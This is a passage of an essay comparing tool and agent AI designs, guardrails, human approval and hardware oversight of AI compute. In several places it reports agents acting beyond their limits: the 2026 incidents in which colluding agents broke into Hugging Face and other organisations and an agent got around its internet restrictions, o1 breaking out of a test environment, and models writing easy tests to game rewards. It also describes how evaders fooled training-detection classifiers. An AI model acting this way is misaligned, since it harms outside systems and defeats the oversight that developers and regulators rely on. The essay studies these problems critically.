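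When the predictor guards its own answers, the 2026 paper compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it says nothing. Silence is the baseline because some harms might happen anyway. If the probabilities were 5 per cent with an answer and 1 per cent without one, the gap in log-odds would be ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.01/0.99), about 1.65, and the system would withhold the answer if the limit were lower than that.

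Like the automated check in Claude Code, a guardrail may make an agent safer, but it does not turn the agent into a tool. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. Scientist AI would therefore need training on the scale of the leading commercial models, and Bengio hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for it.

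LawZero is still some way from that. TRT World reported that it had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an excerpt from a book promoting Canadian ideas, gives the funding as $40 million, possibly because one figure is in US dollars and the other in Canadian. The excerpt reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, but gives no figures for how many harmful actions a guardrail catches or how many harmless ones it blocks.

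A product released soon may not be the system that the safety argument describes. The 2025 plan has a short-term version, which adapts an existing language model to estimate risks, and a long-term version, which developers would train from scratch. The short-term version could be a useful guardrail, but it would start from a model that learned to imitate people, so the arguments for a goal-free predictor would not apply to it, even if it did well in tests.

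### Finding a drug candidate

Drug discovery is a good test of the idea because it requires decisions as well as answers. The table compares how Scientist AI and an agent with access to a laboratory's ordering system would handle the same search. In this example, the agent's user has not required approval for any step.

| Stage | Scientist AI | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | A person decides which disease to study and which side effects are acceptable | A person decides the same things, and sets a budget |
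| Explaining the disease | The system returns theories with probabilities | The agent forms theories and picks one to pursue |
| Choosing an experiment | The system suggests informative experiments, and a person decides which to run | The agent chooses an experiment and orders it |
| Using the result | A person decides whether the result is reliable enough to add to the data | The agent reads the result and revises its plan |
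| Choosing molecules | The system estimates benefit and toxicity, and a person decides which molecules to make | The agent orders the molecules and tests them |
| Starting human trials | A person decides, with the approval of regulators | A person decides, with the approval of regulators |

In the earlier example, the enzyme and receptor theories each have a 50 per cent chance of being true. One experiment blocks the enzyme in patients' cells, which have a 90 per cent chance of recovering under the enzyme theory and 10 per cent under the receptor theory. A second experiment measures a substance in the blood, and the chances of a particular result are 60 and 40 per cent. The expected information from an experiment is the uncertainty about its result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the true theory were known. This is 0.53 bits for the first experiment and 0.03 for the second,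 so Scientist AI would usually suggest the first. If the cells recover, the probability of the enzyme theory rises to 90 per cent, and the molecule's chance of helping rises from 32.5 to 54.5 per cent.

Listing every possible experiment is impossible, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose them. In simulation, the computer draws a candidate experiment, draws a theory according to its weight, and then draws a result assuming the theory is true. Another network learns from many such draws to estimate how informative an experiment would be, and its estimates are used to train the network that proposes experiments.

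But a system that looks for informative experiments already has a goal. The paper defines goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, and this network prefers outcomes that distinguish between the theories. It might favour experiments that interfere with the instruments or with its own code if those looked informative. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments, treat the AI's own computation as outside the simulated world, and have the guardrail screen each proposal. They would also have people run the experiments.

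These precautions limit the network's goal without removing it. The network still optimises each proposal, but it works on one at a time, inside a simulation, and has no project that continues after it answers. This makes it very different from an agent that will do whatever it takes to finish developing a drug, though the difference would shrink if developers rewarded the network for whole sequences of experiments.

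Keeping people in charge may slow research less in biomedicine than in other fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a computer can check many mathematical results at almost no cost, while biological tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. If an experiment takes three weeks, a scientist who spends an hour choosing it adds little delay. In the process Zitnik envisages, scientists choose the experiments, while AI reviews hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to which result. Several AI systems have already produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back is still "often anecdotal". The process also uses agentic methods that learn from the feedback, so having a person choose the experiments does not by itself make the software a pure predictor.

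The design also does not stop anyone from turning Scientist AI into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's "master" program. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and the 2026 guarantees do not cover it. A developer claiming the safe harbour for passive systems would therefore have to control who could build such a loop, or show that the loop worked badly.

### Older and simpler designs

Scientist AI builds on the idea of an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions and so has very few ways to act on the world. Early work on oracles mostly assumed that a superintelligence with its own goals already existed and asked how to contain it. Containment is risky because the system can still influence people through its answers. Even the goal of long-run accuracy could be dangerous, since a system could make its predictions more accurate by making the world more predictable.

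Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two remedies in 2017. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. Its developers score the system only on those occasions, by later comparing the hidden answer with what actually happened, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The method works only for questions whose answers people can later check. Their low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers, which leaves little room for a manipulative message. Bengio's group borrows the idea of a forecast without influence for Scientist AI, but wants to train a system that never develops goals.

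In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single system. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Each service takes a request with a limit on time and resources and returns a product, such as a translation, a molecular design or a new piece of software. Some services would develop others, so the collection could cover almost any task. It would not be a single agent, because no persistent goal would unite the services. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to look for toxic effects and a third to plan their manufacture, with people deciding which results to use.

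Drexler allowed some services to be agents within their tasks, so his plan does not require pure tools. The difficulty comes when the services depend on one another. If one service assigns work to the rest and pursues a result for months, the collection has become an agent even though each part stops on time. The parts might also collude. Drexler's answer was to have systems with different training and information check each other's work. His report proposes a way of organising AI development but does not test experimentally whether a very capable collection would stay under control.

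Developers can also let a system act but train it to give little weight to distant rewards. In reinforcement learning, training typically maximises a sum in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its value. If γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.1 per cent, and if γ is 0, only the next reward counts. A low γ therefore removes the incentive to carry out long plans. Bengio and colleagues mention a short planning horizon as one way to make agents safer.

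This method has had at least a small practical test. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on MONA, a technique that rewards each step separately and adds an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks sensible. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this because the program's success no longer counted towards the reward for writing the tests. The technique relies on the overseer to look ahead. It may also leave intact any planning the model had already learned from human text, and a scaffold can string short steps into a long project.

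In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes composite systems that combine AI models with ordinary software in a way people can monitor and understand. People check the intermediate results of each stage before the next one begins. No single part comes close to AGI, although the whole system may be both general and highly capable. The system lacks autonomy only as long as these checks remain in place. In the drug search, one model might read the literature, another predict protein structures and a third estimate toxicity, while an ordinary program requires a chemist's signature before it sends anything to the laboratory.

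Aguirre wants such limits to come with a guarantee: a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof about the software. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will extend this to scaffolds and eventually to AI models themselves. In the drug search, a proof could establish that the program sends no order without a signature, but not that the chemist understood what she signed.

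## Whether tools stay tools

A chemist who signs every order without reading it has in effect given the software control of the laboratory. Critics of tool AI expect many people to give up control this way, because they think agents will be more profitable than tools and perhaps more intelligent. But their oldest argument is that a capable tool would be hard to make safe even if it remained a tool.

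### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in June 2012. According to the summary on LessWrong, he listed ways a tool would raise specification and safety problems similar to those of an agent, and pointed out that leading thinkers on AGI had not commonly proposed tool AI.

Much of Yudkowsky's reply concerned the step in which the tool reports its plan. Google Maps can do this by drawing a line on a map. A system that plans a cancer treatment has to explain its plan to someone who may not be able to follow the reasoning, so its programmers must decide what makes one explanation better than another. Yudkowsky tried to formalize this with a program that would model the user, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and give the explanation with the best match. Such a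 program would choose its words for their effect on a person, which Karnofsky had hoped a tool would never do.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter on the forum. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease without anyone paying for treatment and makes the prediction come true. If programmers reward accurate beliefs, the system isn't penalized for that answer. If they reward good outcomes instead, the system gains by lying whenever a false belief would lead the user to a better result.

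He also doubted that people could check the answers. If a user asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Karnofsky took comfort from ordinary software, but Yudkowsky replied that most code acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

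Yudkowsky objected mainly to treating an advice-giving planner as an obvious or easy design. He left open whether it was the best one, and he did not argue that a tool must turn into an agent. His point about explanations applies best to a system that chooses explanations for their expected effect. Scientist AI's designers try to rule this out by training on a fixed record. The point applies less to a narrow predictor such as AlphaFold, because a laboratory can test the predicted structure without trusting any explanation.

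Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes how a tool could become an agent. A company might ask a tool for the best plan that its money, energy and staff allow. The tool itself may be the company's most capable resource, so the best plan may be to let it run the project. This can happen without the tool wanting to escape, as long as it gives good advice and the company follows it.

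### Why agents might win

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes an economic claim and a technical one, and they deserve separate treatment because the evidence for them differs. The economic claim is that agents will outcompete tools because people slow the process down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

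1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h, the human's share of the total time, is one half, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. Gwern's example is a trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, which is a severe handicap against rivals that have removed theirs. But the pressure to remove the human is weak when h is small. For a scientist who takes an hour to choose a three-week experiment, h is only about 0.2 per cent.

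People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing and people picked among their suggestions. According to Gwern, games from about 2007 were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. The economic claim is therefore a good reason to think that voluntary restraint will fail. A law that bound every competitor, including foreign ones, would remove much of the advantage of using agents.

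Gwern makes the more surprising technical claim that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions. Part of the argument is nearly true by definition, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer, so it can match any tool and do better wherever an action would help. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The argument does not establish how large the advantage would be.

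The other part is about learning. A clinical trial that may stop early can often need only a fraction of the patients required by a trial of fixed size. Joining the shorter of two queues instead of picking one at random greatly reduces the worst delays, and having a third queue to choose from adds little. Gwern finds similar choices at every level of a neural network, including which parts of the input it focuses on, which examples it learns from, and which experiments it requests.

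Many of these choices, however, stay inside the computer. Attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, is standard in chatbots that take no action in the world, and calling it agency makes the word cover far more than what worries Aguirre. The technical claim is stronger for systems that learn by trying things out, such as by running a program to see whether it works. Even then, a person can often carry out the trial on the system's advice, and the drawback is that this takes longer.

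A network can also pick up some of an agent's skills without acting during training. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, proved good at imitating agents after training only to predict text. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven, whether or not engineers want this. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. That case is evidence about how OpenAI trained o1, but it doesn't show whether a system trained differently would do the same.

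### A hundred lines of code

However a model is trained, somebody can add a scaffold afterwards, and the scaffold can be very small. A well-documented example is mini-SWE-agent, a free program for fixing software. According to its project page, PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, the agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, with somewhat more code to connect it to a model and a computer. The program sends the model a description of the problem. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it and sends back the result, repeating until the model submits a solution.

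Researchers commonly test this loop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked for clarity and solvability. The model must change the code so that it passes a series of automatic tests. In one category on the SWE-bench website, every model uses the same simple loop and has only a command shell, a text window for controlling a computer.

In *SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0 per cent of the problems with mini-SWE-agent by September 2026, at $1.29 each. GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, solved 95.4 per cent at 34 cents each. More elaborate commercial scaffolds did no better in the few direct comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 per cent in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's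 coding product.

These scores probably overstate what the models can do with unfamiliar software. Epoch AI (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed, and an OpenAI audit in February found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because the top scores leave little room for improvement. But the differences between models are still informative. Command A, a much weaker model, solved only 7.8 per cent of the problems with the same loop, so the loop contributes little unless the model is already capable.

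The comparison with no scaffold at all is less one-sided. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro all the relevant software in one very long prompt and asked for the solution. The model could not run commands or look anything up. It solved 38 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, against 32 per cent for approaches with carefully tuned agent scaffolds. Using Claude 3.7 for the second of two stages raised the result to 48.6 per cent. This setup is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since a programmer could read the proposed change and decide whether to use it.

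*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) was less favourable to single prompts. In the small loop, DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 30.3 per cent of a sample of 100 problems and Qwen3-32B solved 15.2 per cent, and the paper concluded that the benchmark was much better suited to such loops than to one long prompt. Both papers used models that are now old, so they don't measure how much the best current ones gain from acting. They do suggest that a tool can fix a fault when everything relevant fits in the prompt, but is at a disadvantage when the only way to find the fault is to try changes and see what breaks.

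A hundred lines of free code is a modest modification. A general model that scores above 90 per cent with that code could therefore hardly qualify for Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems, even if its developer sold it only as a chatbot.

### How people treat the approval prompt

A scaffold can still ask a person for approval before every action. Many Claude Code users turn this off, as its automatic-approval figures show, but those who leave it on do not check much either. Anthropic reports that they approve 97 per cent of permission requests, though this alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

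A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused the command, while the company's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Refusals also fell with repetition, from about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. The testers had no real project to protect, which may have made them less careful than people at work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unsupervised runs. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to either factor.

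People pay more attention to larger choices. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents and 3 per cent of its single permission requests. A rule requiring a person's approval would therefore do more good at the few points where there is something to decide. But the software would carry out the steps between those points by itself, which would make it a supervised agent rather than a tool.

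Experienced users seem to supervise in this looser way. They interrupt Claude Code in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build products, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. People are thus least often involved in the tasks that most need judgement, partly because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one.

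### How far practice has moved

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that a model can complete half of the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this time horizon as about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

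The recent numbers are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few that could measure its limit. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than the chart suggests. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

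People also give agents less time than METR's horizons might suggest. Half of turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months before. These figures measure how long the agent runs, while METR's horizons measure how long tasks take people, so the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic still concludes that its models could work more independently than users let them.

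Use of agents is spreading all the same. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Outside software, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. A limit on agents would now have to remove products that many people use every day, which was not true when Karnofsky proposed the idea.

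### What a limit would cost

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. He says that users have barely begun to exploit existing systems, that narrow systems already exceed human ability at tasks such as games and some scientific predictions, and that millions of capable researchers would achieve more with better tools. He concedes that cures for some diseases would come later, which he considers a real loss. But he argues that people can build AGI later, once somebody knows how to do so safely, and that they may be unable to undo a mistake if they build it sooner.

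His estimate depends on his broad definition of a tool, which still allows narrow, controllable agents. The loss would be larger if a person had to be involved in every decision. As one measure of the difference, Anthropic reports that its business customers submit about 25 per cent more code changes with auto mode than without it. Customers chose whether to use the setting, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the customers or their projects.

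Writing more code also doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. In findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law would predict this if writing code were only one part of producing software that people want. The benefit lost under a strict limit would then be closer to the gain in releases, or in downloads, than to the gain in code.

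Agents still compare poorly with people on some open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated the budget up to which each model achieves more per dollar than a person. That budget ranged from zero to $3,300. The two best models made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, an improvement that would have cost roughly $2,500 to $3,750 in human labour. METR considers the labour cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

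The largest reported gain comes from AI development. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published report.

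Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress. This partly supports Aguirre, because it suggests that people can gain a great deal while remaining in charge of the research. But an assistant in this sense can include a coding agent that works by itself between instructions, so the finding does not show that people would gain as much from systems that never act. The benefit here is also faster progress toward more powerful AI, which Aguirre would gladly give up.

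### The incidents of 2026

The case for accepting these drawbacks grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when several laboratories' agents accessed outside systems without permission. In the most serious incident, from 11 to 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could attack computer systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that the company did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

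METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they didn't need to be hostile to it to do so.

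Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported that month. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). The Associated Press (September 2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

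Supporters of a limit can point out that these failures occurred at companies with exceptional expertise, in tests that were supposed to be contained. The agents pursued an ordinary goal through means nobody had authorised, which is roughly what Aguirre's argument predicts. A system that only returned answers could not have broken into anything unless a person or a scaffold carried out its suggestions. OpenAI itself responded with a temporary tool limit, removing its best models' ability to act until it had better safeguards.

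Others conclude that agents can stay but need better safeguards. The known breaches happened during testing and training, where the isolation was faulty and developers often wanted the models to practise attacks. Everyday products have other protections. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), which appeared before the July break-in, acknowledges that agents have more opportunities to misread what a user wants but describes gains in productivity. Results from Anthropic's auto mode give this view some support. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

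That comparison mostly concerns well-meaning users and agents, whereas the July incident involved hundreds of agents in a coordinated attack. In tests with artificial attacks, the automated check still missed 7 per cent after improvements. If each attempt independently had a 7 per cent chance of getting through, there would be a 52 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded, and a 97 per cent chance with fifty. Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent rate does not describe ordinary use, and a real system would have other defences. But a check that works well for one programmer may fail against a persistent group of capable agents.

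The evidence so far supports different rules for different systems. A company can reasonably let an ordinary coding agent work inside a restricted project, where most mistakes can be undone. The incidents make a much stronger case for keeping the most capable models away from outside systems until someone other than the developer has tested their containment. This rule would be narrower than a general limit on agents and closer to what OpenAI did in September.

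### Misuse of obedient tools

Karnofsky had already conceded to Tallinn that an obedient tool can serve a dangerous owner. Aguirre gives the example of someone who wants to make a chemical weapon. Today that person needs enough money to hire chemists and must persuade them to take part in something plainly wrong. With a capable tool, they could get the expertise without involving anyone who might object. The tool could also help people run scams, impersonate others or produce material that manipulates a particular person.

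He replies that improved versions of current safeguards may be enough for systems whose developers control access to them. If anyone can download and modify a powerful model, users can probably remove its safeguards, so he would restrict what developers may release, much as governments restrict details of nuclear technology. To counter impersonation, he proposes legal liability and labels that record where content came from. He is least confident about manipulation, because governments have failed to control social media that compete for attention.

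A second difficulty is that restricting release leaves the strongest tools with a few companies and governments. Aguirre acknowledges this, but doubts that open release would spread power very far, noting that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He would instead support public and non-profit developers, require companies to pay the people whose data they use, and let governments hold shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to citizens. He also wants widely available assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

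His first remedy for concentrated power is the limit on AGI, since a system that can replace whole groups of people lets its owner do without them. This argument has some force because an official or an engineer can refuse an order, and a tool that needs people to carry out its plans leaves them that opportunity. But a tool can make a small loyal staff as productive as a large one, which reduces the number of people whose refusal would matter. The other remedies depend on governments being willing to share power, and the controls on chips would give those same governments more influence over AI.

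Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe", provided they stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of early 2025. Developers have since built systems well beyond that level.

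## What a chip can report about its location and its software

A government that limited agents would need a way to find them, and chips already record a good deal about their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty possible controls, reports that Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. With the right keys and software, a chip can also prove its identity, its approximate location and which program is loaded.

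Most of this information has little to do with agency. The table compares an agent with a chatbot that runs on the same model.

| Signal | What it measures | Does it separate the agent from the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | How much arithmetic the chip does | No. Both need the same arithmetic for each word, and a busy chatbot can need more in total |
| Memory traffic | How much data the chip stores and moves | Weakly. Agents reuse long stretches of earlier text, but so do long conversations |
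| Power | How hard the chip is working from moment to moment | Weakly. A lone agent works in bursts, but the bursts disappear when many users share the chip |
| Network traffic | How much data goes to other chips and to the outside | Weakly. Messages from a scaffold can look like messages from a person |
| Identity | Which chip it is | No |
| Location | Roughly where the chip is | No |
| Software fingerprint | Exactly which code and weights somebody loaded | Yes for a scaffold on the same machine, no for one elsewhere |

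### Recognising training

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a computer is doing without reading its code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) discusses it as something cloud companies could do for regulators. They would first determine whether a customer's job involves AI, then which stage of a model's lifecycle it belongs to. Researchers record signals from known jobs, train a classifier on the recordings and apply it to unknown jobs.

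Such classifiers are often said to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Ansari traces this figure to work with recordings from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster. That work covered ten types of model and used data on power, network traffic, processor activity and memory use. Nobody was trying to hide anything when the recordings were made, so the figure applies to a cooperative data centre.

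Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether hidden training can be detected. They ran 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and read nine standard counters once a second. Their classifier correctly determined whether a job was training about 98.2 per cent of the time.

The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and raised a false alarm on 3.1 per cent of everything else. Those rates are less impressive if training is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 recordings were of training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more training.

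Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in twenty ways, for example by slowing it down, mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the hardest test, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training. Tricks of this kind fooled the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After the researchers retrained it on some of these tricks, it caught 43 to 87 per cent of those it had not seen.

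Training is hard to hide because it uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text. Training runs the model and then calculates how to change each weight, and this second step, called the backward pass, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first. Someone hiding a training run can spread out the energy use but can't avoid it.

All this assumes that the counter readings are genuine. Software reads the counters, so an operator who controls the software could report invented numbers or replay a recording of a harmless job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI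 work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had seen the other three, and in three cases it caught at least 99 per cent of the training. The exception mixed inference with LoRA, a lighter form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and the classifier caught between 48 and 88 per cent of it. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power as the weights change raised this to at least 98 per cent. But these results come from one chip, and an inspector would need access to the power cables of every chip to be checked.

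A meter on a whole building would be much easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Varying the amount of work in each cycle could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also raised the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

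The power data for this study came from a simulation, so data from a real data centre may be harder to interpret. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off. Still, the three studies together are reasonable evidence that regulators could detect large training runs even if the operator objected. That would help them enforce a cap on training but not find agents.

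### Whether an agent leaves a trace

These classifiers sort jobs into training and inference, and two of the three studies add a category for everything else. Agents and chatbots both count as inference. No published classifier appears to use hardware signals to separate agents from other inference.

Some evidence about whether it could be done comes from engineers who want to run agents more cheaply. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a coding agent and a chat service on the same server, with the same model. The server's two GPUs drew about 800 watts while the agent's model was writing, and about 150 watts while the agent was running commands or tests, which use the main processor. The chat service handled many requests at once, so the GPUs drew power more steadily, averaging 660 to 800 watts depending on how busy the service was.

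The bursts probably have more to do with sharing a server than with agency, because the comparison is between one agent and a crowd of chatbot users. A single chatbot user also leaves the GPUs idle while reading the answer, and many agents on one server would fill one another's idle time, just as the chat users did.

Memory use might offer a better clue that a chip is running an agent. A model stores intermediate results for text it has already read in a KV cache to avoid processing that text again. An agent repeatedly sends the model the same growing history. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that with good caching, most of an agent's input is reused from one step to the next, and most of the remaining work is writing. Caching therefore cuts down the long reading phases, which draw more power than writing and would otherwise be one of the more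 obvious signs of an agent.

Records from real services also show how much agent and chatbot workloads overlap. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined one day's use of three agent products, including more than 35,000 sessions with a coding agent. Sessions spent far more time idle than working, partly while waiting for a person to think or approve something. *TraceLab* (2026) found frequent idle gaps and long repeated histories in the work of coding agents. Discussing a long document with a chatbot for an afternoon would produce much the same pattern.

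A classifier might still learn to distinguish typical agents from typical chats, perhaps by the timing of requests, since a program usually replies faster than a person. But it would be much easier to fool than a classifier that detects training, because training requires a backward pass, while an agent uses the same arithmetic as a chatbot. An operator could add random pauses, mix the agent's requests with those of ordinary users, or send successive steps to different chips. Large services already spread steps across chips to some extent. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) examined cases where consecutive calls to one model went to different deployments, so no single machine handled the whole task.

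Some of these disguises would save money. On the server that Luo and colleagues tested, the energy needed per word fell by more than two-thirds when requests rose from one to sixteen a second. An operator who hid an agent's requests among many others would be running the server as any efficient service does.

The company that serves the model is better placed than the chip to limit agents, because it handles the text. It can see when a model asks to run a command, and it can refuse. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion survey of controls on running models, found commercial versions of 15 of the 20 controls it covers, including rules on which tools an agent may use. None of the 20 controls in Ansari's hardware survey acts on an agent's individual actions. But a company can only apply its rules to customers who use its service, and Ansari rates none of the controls as adequate when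 a capable state runs the model itself.

Ordinary monitoring can miss important agent behavior even with access to the server. *MI9* (2025), which proposes a system for supervising agents, argues that standard records of responses and delays don't show when an agent changes its goal or combines tools in an unexpected way. Its system would record these events in the agent's own software, which again requires control over the scaffold.

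### From a fused key to a signed report

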